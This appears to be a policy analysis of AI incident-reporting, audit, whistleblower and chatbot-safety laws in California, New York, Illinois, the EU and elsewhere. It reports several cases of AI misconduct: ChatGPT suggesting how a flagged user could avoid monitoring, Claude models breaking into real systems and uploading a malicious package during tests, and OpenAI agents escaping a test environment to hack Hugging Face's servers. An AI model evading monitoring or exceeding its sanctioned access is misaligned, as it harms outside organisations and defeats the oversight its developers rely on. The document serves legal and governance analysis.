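|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Exempt from public-records requests; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same definition | AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Exempt; annual summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
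| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Same definition | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; same 24-hour rule | Exempt; annual summary from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Authority in the member state where it happened | 2, 10 or 15 days | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Set by each member state |
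| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Same protection | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |

### If a flagged user kills people

SB 53 was in force when the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened in February 2026, but none of its four clauses seems to have required OpenAI to report the shooting to California.

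The weights clause doesn't apply, because nobody stole or altered a model. The catastrophe clause doesn't apply either, because it requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The attacker killed eight people and injured about 25, which makes about 33 casualties even if every injury was serious.

A higher death toll alone wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the incident. ChatGPT would also have had to help with a weapon of mass destruction, act without meaningful human oversight or evade someone's control. Talking to a person about guns meets none of these conditions. OpenAI also didn't lose control of ChatGPT in the ordinary sense, because the chatbot was answering a user's messages as designed.

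It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. Mark Follman reported in Mother Jones that ChatGPT suggested a way for the attacker to avoid another flag. A lawyer could argue that the model used a deceptive technique to defeat OpenAI's monitoring. But the behaviour must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Advice that helps one user hide violent conversations probably doesn't meet that test, although the same advice to someone making a biological weapon might.

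The answer would be the same in New York and Illinois if such a shooting happened in 2027, because their laws use the same definitions. Their shorter deadlines would not change it.

Under the EU AI Act, a single death counts as a serious incident. Article 73, which will require developers of high-risk systems to report such incidents, does not apply yet. Even once it applies, it won't cover an ordinary conversation with ChatGPT, because a general chatbot isn't high-risk unless someone uses it for a purpose on the EU's list, such as screening job applicants.

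Article 55 might apply. Suppose a user in Belgium asks a chatbot how to modify a gun, receives useful instructions and kills a neighbour. The chatbot's answer may have indirectly led to the death, so the company should probably report it to the AI Office within ten days of learning about the connection. Now suppose the user only told the chatbot about his plan, the chatbot refused to help, and an employee who read the conversation decided not to call the police. In this version, it is much harder to argue that the AI system led to the death, because any mistake was the employee's.

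The laws therefore deal poorly with the decision that Canadian ministers wanted OpenAI to explain, because they cover failures of AI systems and a human usually makes the decision not to refer someone to the police. Adding "a user whom the company had flagged for violence later killed or seriously injured someone" to the list of reporting triggers would close this gap by informing a regulator of the worst outcomes of companies' escalation policies.

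### When Claude broke into real systems

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

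This looks like the kind of failure that a frontier AI law should cover. But SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report it:

- **Weights.** The models broke into other organisations' systems. Nobody had gained unauthorised access to Claude's own weights.
- **Loss of control.** Anthropic arguably lost control of the models when they left the intended test environment, but there is no report that anyone died or was injured.
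- **Deception.** Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. If it had, the exception for tests might not have applied, because these tests measured hacking ability and weren't designed to provoke deception.
- **Catastrophe.** A model that hacks a real company without meaningful supervision is doing one of the three things on the law's list. The harm, however, appears to have been far below 50 casualties or $1 billion.

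The catastrophe clause covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" but doesn't separately state how large the harm must be. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when there is a catastrophe. But if a malicious package in a public repository could spread to many computers, creating a foreseeable risk of $1 billion in damage, even minor damage might count as the risk materialising. Cal OES could say publicly which reading it prefers, so that developers wouldn't have to guess.

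The argument for reporting is stronger under EU law, because the code of practice specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline. Anthropic could still argue that these breaches weren't serious or that the duty doesn't cover tests, particularly tests of a model it hadn't yet released in the EU. If a model opened files containing personal data, a regulator might also argue that the incident violated obligations protecting fundamental rights.

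Anthropic's public account therefore seems to have been largely voluntary. The company may also have filed a confidential report in California, but outsiders have no way to find out. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also published such accounts in July. In ten test runs, the institute recorded 19 events in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

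The public learned a great deal from these voluntary accounts but had to trust the developers on important points. If SB 53 did require Anthropic to report deception, Anthropic would be the first to judge whether its model had deceived it. A company that judged wrongly, honestly or not, might never tell the regulator that possible deception had come up.

SB 53 gives California two other ways to learn about such events. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They must also publish a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. California can fine them for not following it, so a promise in the framework to report every break-in during testing would be enforceable, but a company would face no penalty for leaving that promise out.

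### Should developers report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The EU's definition excludes these events. Of SB 53's four clauses, only the deception clause covers some of them. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the two regimes and found that neither imposes a general duty to report near misses.

Sidhu and colleagues report that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) want mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, however minor. The main argument is that luck often determines whether a failure hurts anyone. If one model breaks into a hospital's network and disables life-support equipment while another breaks in and finds nothing to disable, both developers may have made the same mistake. A regulator that hears only about the hospital where patients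 died will learn about the problem later than it could have.

American pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator generally won't penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots therefore have a reason to report errors that nobody else noticed. SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but they don't protect a developer from a penalty or a lawsuit over the conduct it reports, so a company that narrowly avoided a disaster might harm itself by volunteering the details.

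The argument against reporting near misses is that there could be too many. If every dangerous chatbot answer that nobody acted on counts as a near miss, a large company might have thousands a day. Sidhu and colleagues warn of the burden on companies and authorities, especially if officials have to read each report. American police have already had trouble finding the urgent cases among companies' reports of child abuse material.

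A law should define reportable incidents carefully. It could require developers to report any case in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system, whether or not it did damage. This would have covered Anthropic's four incidents. It would probably produce a manageable number of reports for now, since even the UK institute's total was 19. For more common failures, such as dangerous answers, companies could report monthly totals with a few randomly chosen examples.

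Some harms are also hard to detect from individual reports. Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot encourage suicide, and 60 users die after separate conversations. The total exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50, but the deaths must come from a "single incident". The company could argue that there were 60 incidents with one death each. It could also argue that the chatbot did none of the three things on the law's list. Gomez and colleagues found that neither California nor the EU has a mechanism for combining related incidents that are individually too small to report. They also found no mechanism for escalating an incident on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible.

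Developers won't detect every incident, either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. These incidents arose in running a commercial service, so the share may be different for dangerous behaviour, but the finding is still a good reason to accept reports from outside the company. All three states will let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but officials are required to review only those from developers. A user who sees something alarming is also unlikely to know whether it meets the legal definition.

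### One regulator or several?

A developer that has a critical safety incident in 2027 may have to notify at least four authorities: California's emergency services office, New York's AI office, and Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general. If someone in the EU died, the developer would probably also have to notify the EU's AI Office. The deadlines would range from 72 hours to 15 days, unless the danger was imminent. Preparing several reports would take some of the safety staff's time away from the incident, but the American forms are short, so this burden should be small.

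Each of the three states can let developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule. New York would still require a copy of every report, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that also required independent audits. A single federal system could therefore reduce duplicate reporting, but it would have to meet each state's conditions.

The European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and researchers at CSET also disagree about what a report should contain. Sidhu and colleagues compared their forms. The Commission's draft asks what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves a definite explanation for the final report. The OECD asks from the start whether the AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether misuse or human error played a part. CSET asks for more technical documentation. The Commission's approach makes more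 sense in the first few days, when the company may not know the cause. The OECD's categories would make it easier to compare hundreds of completed reports.

Elsewhere, incident reports often go to regulators that weren't designed for AI. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer of their own. They found that most reporting duties rely on channels created by other laws and usually fall on the organisations that deploy or buy an AI system, not the company that built the model. Only 22% of the AI provisions they examined, which covered reporting and three other areas, were in binding law.

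Reporting AI incidents to existing regulators has some advantages. A banking regulator understands payment failures better than a new AI office would, and it already has staff and legal powers. But suppose the same flaw in a model causes a bank's chatbot to reveal customers' accounts and a hospital's chatbot to recommend the wrong dose. The bank tells its financial regulator and the hospital tells a health authority. The regulators may not realise that the two failures have a common cause, and the model's developer might not have to tell anyone. Companies could keep reporting to their usual regulators if those regulators sent a copy of each AI-related report to one central body.

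Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements between companies and governments.

### Should the reports be public?

California's legislature justified keeping incident reports secret on the grounds that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This argument is persuasive while the danger continues. If a developer discovers a prompt that makes its model help with a biological weapon, publishing the report before the developer has fixed the problem would be reckless. Secrecy may also make companies more candid, since the press is less likely to see their reports.

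The case for permanent secrecy is weaker, because other developers may have the same flaw and could fix it if they knew about it. California can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 doesn't require it to warn other developers. A regulator could publish an account of what happened and why after the company had fixed the problem, leaving out the dangerous details.

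The states have chosen annual summaries of anonymised, combined information instead. These may contain very little, because only a few companies train models large enough for the laws to cover. If California received one report in a year, even a brief description might reveal which company sent it, so officials might publish only the number of reports.

Databases of publicly known incidents contain more detail. The AI Incident Database, which collects media reports and public submissions, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. But the increase could partly reflect more journalists writing about AI. These databases also miss anything that a company has kept private, which is the main reason to make reporting mandatory.

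No regulator appears to have published what it has received under any of these laws. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's schedule for these reports, shows none filed so far. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes a portal that accepts confidential submissions from developers and the public, but gives no count of them. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The EU's AI Office doesn't seem to have released any figures under Article 55.

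California's summary could easily show that the state reviewed no critical safety incidents in 2026. That could mean no incident met the law's definitions, since even four break-ins by Claude probably didn't. It could also mean that developers failed to notice incidents or chose not to report them. Cal OES could make the figure more useful by publishing how many reports it received from developers and from the public, and how many it decided didn't qualify.

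## Who can check that a company follows its own policy?

Canada's AI minister said Sam Altman had agreed that OpenAI would re-examine its old flagged cases, but the public has no way to confirm that it did. Disclosure laws don't let the public confirm that a company follows its own rules, either. Under Bill C-34, a company could truthfully write that its rules require two investigators to decide each case, even if one investigator usually decides the weekend cases alone.

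A company's published figures can't settle whether it follows its own policy, because the company compiles them. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) notes that critics have often questioned the reliability of the data online platforms publish about themselves. California and New York require AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but the law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow them. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most were weaker at verification and accountability than at setting up institutions.

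An outside auditor, a government inspector or an employee could compare the written policy with what the company actually does.

### Audits in Illinois and the EU

Illinois is the only American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, its SB 315 will make large frontier developers hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer has published and followed a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risks.

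The Illinois General Assembly's text lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives AI safety specialists about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

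These audits won't cover referrals to the police. The framework deals only with catastrophic risks, so an auditor could approve OpenAI's without reading any flagged conversations.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires annual audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. These audits cover many duties, including the Article 18 duty to report suspected threats to life. This makes them the closest existing check on referrals, but they apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine.

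| | Illinois SB 315 | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the auditor | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | The platform; the fee can't depend on the result |
| What the auditor examines | The framework for catastrophic risks, whether the developer follows it, and internal controls | Compliance with the DSA's duties, including content moderation, risk assessment and reports of threats to life |
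| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days | The report and the platform's response, without confidential information, within three months |
| What the government sees | The redacted report | The full report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 6% of worldwide annual revenue |

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the first European audits, in 2024, resulted in negative opinions for 18 of 19 services, all except Wikipedia. In 2025, 19 services received negative opinions, while the pornographic site Stripchat passed outright and Snapchat passed with comments. Two others had not published their reports.

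These results sound worse than they are, because a platform that fails a single obligation receives a negative opinion overall. Platforms did worst on the duty to tell people promptly what they had decided about reported content and how to challenge the decision. According to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*, 43% of audit reports gave a negative opinion on this duty.

The audits also had problems. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, from the DSA Observatory, a research group at the University of Amsterdam, criticises auditors for limited testing and for failing to set criteria for compliance. Some also left gaps on the subjects the Commission was investigating, which were the ones that worried it most. Zornetta examined the reports on 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

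### Inspections by a regulator

A regulator can choose which files to open without relying on an auditor the company has hired. Unlike a one-off information order, regular inspections also let it return to see whether the company has fixed a problem. Under the DSA, the European Commission can enter a company's premises, examine its records and demand access to its databases. Bill C-34 would give Canada inspectors too. SB 315 doesn't provide for inspectors, so Illinois officials will depend on the redacted audit report unless they open an investigation.

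The main limitation is staff time. KPMG counted 58 European Commission requests for information under the Digital Services Act, which led to 15 investigations. Only three had finished, two with binding commitments and one with a fine. At that pace, a regulator couldn't re-examine thousands of referral decisions at every chatbot company each year.

Governments also tend to wait for a public scandal before acting, as Canada did with OpenAI. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around 1 October 2026 as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. By then, news reports had described several cases of OpenAI's AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems.

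Government inspectors who read thousands of private chats to check whether a company should have called the police could see conversations that the police would need a warrant to read. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by inspecting the company's log of decisions, including the times, recommendations and reasons. An outside auditor would review the chats, and the regulator would read them only in a few disputed cases.

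### Protection for employees

Employees may know about problems that no auditor thinks to look for. The public learned about the Tumbler Ridge account because people with inside knowledge talked to the Wall Street Journal.

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing some employees for disclosing information to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, but only "covered employees", who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve a violation. It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee.

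Legislators removed contractors from these protections before the bill passed, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That could matter for escalation, because technology companies often use contractors to review content.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and it lets employees who win retaliation cases recover legal fees. Illinois has similar rules and lets employees use a state hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

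Suppose a reviewer thinks her manager was wrong not to report a user who was planning to shoot his colleagues. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect her if she told the attorney general, because the manager hasn't violated SB 53 and the danger doesn't meet its definition of a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of other legal violations, but the company had no legal duty to call the police. It is unclear whether that law would protect her if she called the police herself, since any crime would be the user's, not her employer's.

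Under a law that required companies to follow their published escalation policies, she could report a legal violation if the manager had ignored the policy.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026, shows how uncertain an insider's position can be. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Two of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

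OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons.

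According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs.

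The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Each has also described the dismissal publicly, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked.
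- Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The researchers' joint letter adds that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

The researchers may have broken a confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may still have treated them more harshly because their work was inconvenient. Disappearing messages could indicate a leak or ordinary caution. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the researchers shared, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

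The law may not protect the researchers even if their account is accurate. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, said that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private outsiders or the press. He thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups. That is a reasonable general rule, because a company couldn't keep its systems secure if any employee could send model designs to a group they trusted. But the rule would leave the Wall Street Journal's sources on Tumbler Ridge unprotected.

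The case for protecting employees is stronger when they speak to an auditor than to other outsiders. Illinois's SB 315 lists the people employees can safely disclose information to, but the auditor isn't on the list. An employee who volunteers something embarrassing to the auditor could therefore be taking a risk. Legislators could fix this by adding the auditor.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that their letter also describes two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to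 move quickly so the models could ship on time.

### What an audit of escalation would examine

An audit of escalation would mainly concern the cases a company flagged but didn't refer to the police. The auditor would read a sample of them and decide whether the company had applied its own criteria correctly. The sample wouldn't include dangerous conversations that the software never flagged, so the auditor should also send invented ones through test accounts and see what happens to them.

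The auditor should also measure how often reviewers agree. Suppose two reviewers independently assess the same 100 cases. Each refers five, but only two of those are the same. They agree on 94 of the 100 cases, but 92 of those are cases that neither refers. They agree on only two of the eight cases that at least one of them refers.

Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance. A value of 0 means two reviewers agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. Two reviewers who each referred 5% of cases at random would agree 90.5% of the time, so if they actually agree 94% of the time, kappa is (94 − 90.5) / (100 − 90.5), or about 0.37. A low score would suggest that whether a case is referred depends on who reads the chat.

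The auditor should also measure the time from the flag to the first human review, and from that review to the final decision. It should look closely at the slowest cases, because an average could hide them. A company might decide most cases within an hour but leave some of those flagged on a Friday night until Monday.

Finally, the auditor should examine every case where a manager overruled a reviewer, since there are probably few enough to read them all. If managers block 40 recommended referrals and never order one that reviewers rejected, they may be protecting the company's image, or the reviewers may be too quick to recommend referrals. The recorded reasons should help show which. The auditor would also need to interview reviewers privately, because a manager who discourages a referral in conversation may leave no record. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's management overruled its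 reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case, and an auditor reviewing overrides could have raised the issue months before the attack.

### How many cases to read

Suppose a company flagged 50,000 cases last year that it didn't refer. An auditor draws 300 of them at random and concludes that none should have been referred. If the true share of missed cases is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 cases without finding one is:

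(1 − *p*)^300

When *p* is 1%, this chance is about 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the company missed no more than about 1% of cases. Statisticians call this the "rule of three", because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases in the sample. One per cent of 50,000 is 500, so even if the auditor finds no missed cases in the sample, the company could still have missed up to 500 overall.

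The sample is too small to rule out 500 cases that met the company's own threshold for a referral. The actual number may be lower, and users who met the threshold wouldn't necessarily attack someone. To rule out more than 50 such cases, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 cases and find no mistakes.

A better approach is to read more of the cases where a mistake is most likely. These might include cases where the user had one of the highest risk scores or came back after a ban, and cases where a reviewer recommended a referral. The Tumbler Ridge account would probably have been included, because some employees reportedly wanted to refer it.

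Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 cases are high-risk, and the company wrongly failed to refer 80 of these and 20 of the other 48,000. The auditor can read 300 cases in total:

| Sample | Missed cases the auditor would expect to find | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 from all cases at random | 0.6 | 45% |
| 200 high-risk cases and 100 others | 8 | More than 99.9% |

The eight mistakes in the second sample of 200 high-risk cases suggest an error rate of 4% in that group, or about 80 cases. The auditor must not apply that rate to all 50,000 cases, because the overall rate is much lower.

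Oversampling also makes the estimate for the remaining cases less precise. If the auditor reads only 100 of the other 48,000 cases and finds no mistakes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3%, or 1,440 missed cases. By reading 300 from each group, the auditor could reduce that limit to about 480 and still find most kinds of serious failure among the high-risk cases. A review of 600 cases seems a modest burden for a company with billions in revenue.

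### Objections to an audit

Most of the people whose chats an auditor reads will be harmless, and some will have written about abuse or mental illness. The audit would show their words to another stranger, probably without their knowledge. The company could remove names and make the auditor read the chats on its premises without copying them, as Illinois allows for its audits. The chats still wouldn't be fully anonymous, since people often reveal who they are in what they write. But 600 conversations is far fewer than the company's own employees read, and the audit might reveal that those employees were reporting harmless people too often.

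An auditor might also find a user who still seems dangerous. The rules should state whom the auditor must tell and how quickly. Otherwise, a confidentiality agreement could prevent an urgent warning.

Another objection is that companies choose and pay their auditors, who may go easy on them to keep the work. The European results show that paid auditors do criticise their clients, but also that criticism can cost them the job. FTI Consulting was unusually critical in its first audit of the social network X, including on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced it with another firm, BDO, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

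SB 315 bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but a developer could still pay a critical auditor in full and hire someone else the next year. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the developer for the work. Illinois already plans to make large developers pay a share of the cost of administering SB 315, so it could collect audit fees the same way.

The most difficult objection is that nobody has agreed on what a correct referral is. European auditors have had this problem even with platforms' duty to let users label their posts as advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared the audits of eight platforms and found that auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested compliance with varying rigour, yet passed every platform. Judging whether someone's violent fantasies are a credible threat is much harder.

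An auditor can judge a company by the company's own criteria, but a company with a vague policy would then pass more easily than one with a precise policy. Regulators could discourage vague policies by requiring criteria clear enough for two trained reviewers to reach the same decision most of the time. They could also have auditors give the same 100 invented cases to reviewers at every company. If OpenAI's reviewers referred 12 of them and another company's referred two, regulators could ask both companies to explain the cases on which they differed.

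## Should chatbots have laws of their own?

Audits and police referrals deal with conversations that have already become dangerous. Some governments have also written rules for how chatbots themselves must behave, such as how they must respond when a user mentions suicide. American states introduced almost 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 had become law by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). These laws overwhelmingly aim to protect users from emotional harm rather than other people from dangerous users. Several states focused on children because a White House order that discourages state AI laws makes an exception for child safety.

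### What the laws require in a crisis

The laws of New York and California differ widely, even within each state:

| Law | What the company must do in a crisis | What it must report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 (since November 2025) | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and refer the user to a crisis service | Nothing | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 (since January 2026) | Refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service | From July 2027, its protocols and the yearly number of referrals | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
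| New York, Article 48 (from January 2027) | Keep the chatbot from promoting suicide or self-harm to a minor; no referral required | Nothing | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus other remedies |
| California SB 1119 (mostly from July 2027) | Refer a child to a crisis service; if the danger is credible and imminent, notify a parent or offer a direct connection to a helpline | Summaries of safety audits | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one; an injured child can also sue |

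New York passed the first of these laws in May 2025. Its crisis rule, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), covers only suicide and self-harm. The full text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), leaves enforcement to the attorney general. A company that broke the rule every day for a year could be fined about $5.5 million, which OpenAI could easily afford.

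An earlier proposal for the same law, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have required a protocol for "possible physical harm to others expressed by a user". It would also have let people sue a company if they were harmed because it lacked one. That wording might have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's long fantasies about killing, which may not amount to the "intention" that Canada's Bill C-34 requires. But the company would only have had to refer her to a crisis service. The version New York enacted doesn't mention harm to others.

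California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to publish details of its crisis protocol and tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals its chatbot made in the previous calendar year. The office will post the data online. The count will be hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many people received a referral or whether they contacted the crisis service. If one chatbot makes ten times as many referrals as a rival of the same size, it may have more distressed users, or it may have a lower threshold for referring them, such as any mention of a funeral.

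Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September 2026 (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). The state Senate had passed it by 39 votes to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

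Under the law, the text of which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, a company that determines there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a quick way to reach a helpline. A company that offers a button for calling 988 could comply without telling the parents, so Lecher overstates the requirement in writing that a company will have to alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law does require a company to notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

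SB 1119 doesn't define "credible and imminent", words that also appeared in OpenAI's old threshold for calling the police. A company could decide that a child with a believable plan for next month doesn't meet the test.

SB 1119 requires more of companies before a crisis. A company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. By default, a child can use a company's chatbots for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. From 2029, companies need an independent audit every two years, although those with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. Penalties grow with the number of children affected, so a negligent violation that affected 100,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million.

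The law replaces SB 243's protections for known minors, such as reminders to take a break, but it appears to delete them in January 2027, six months before the new rules start. The general duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service remains in force.

New York's second law, Article 48, bans certain features instead of prescribing a crisis protocol. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The law's text, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature that companies may not provide to minors, including flattery, claims to have human emotions and encouragement to keep conversations secret. Companies must also check users' ages before offering these features to adults.

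One of these bans could make a crisis harder to recognise. It prohibits a chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health that it acquired in an earlier session. If a boy tells the chatbot on Monday that he has collected pills and asks on Tuesday how many are dangerous, the chatbot may have to respond to the question without considering what he said on Monday. A company could argue that a separate safety classifier may still connect the two conversations, because the ban covers only features of the chatbot. California avoids this problem by allowing chatbots to remember information necessary for a child's safety.

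Britain has extended an existing law instead of writing a separate one. In 2026, it created powers to bring chatbots under the Online Safety Act, which didn't cover the standalone version of Grok when Ofcom investigated X. The Act mainly requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and content harmful to children. It imposes no general duty to tell the police about a user who threatens violence. How ministers use the new powers will determine what chatbot companies must do in a crisis and what they must report.

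Members of the House of Lords also sought a criminal offence for chatbots, but it did not become law in the form they proposed. Companies would fear prosecution more than a fine, but a prosecution would be harder to win, because developers often can't predict how a chatbot will answer and prosecutors would normally have to prove that someone was at fault.

### Which chatbots do the laws cover?

Canada's Bill C-34 applies to a system that is "capable of being used" to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, including friendship or therapeutic support, whatever the company's reason for building it. New York's Article 47 covers a system only if it is "designed to simulate" such a relationship and also remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters.

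Three invented products illustrate the difference. The first is a general assistant that people use for work, homework and sometimes company. The second is an app that offers a virtual girlfriend. The third is a furniture shop's help bot, which runs on a general model and will discuss other subjects if a customer insists.

| Definition | General assistant | Companion app | Shop's help bot |
|---|---|---|---|
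| Bill C-34: "capable of being used" to simulate a relationship | Yes | Yes | Possibly, unless regulations exclude it |
| California SB 243 and SB 1119: "capable of meeting a user's social needs" | Probably | Yes | No, if people use it only for customer service |
| New York, Article 47: "designed to simulate" a relationship | Disputed | Yes, if it has all three features | No |
| New York, Article 48: "ongoing, adaptive responses" | Yes | Yes | Yes, because it can discuss other subjects |
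| Britain's Online Safety Act, before the 2026 powers | Probably only its web search | Only if it has features such as sharing between users or pornography | No |

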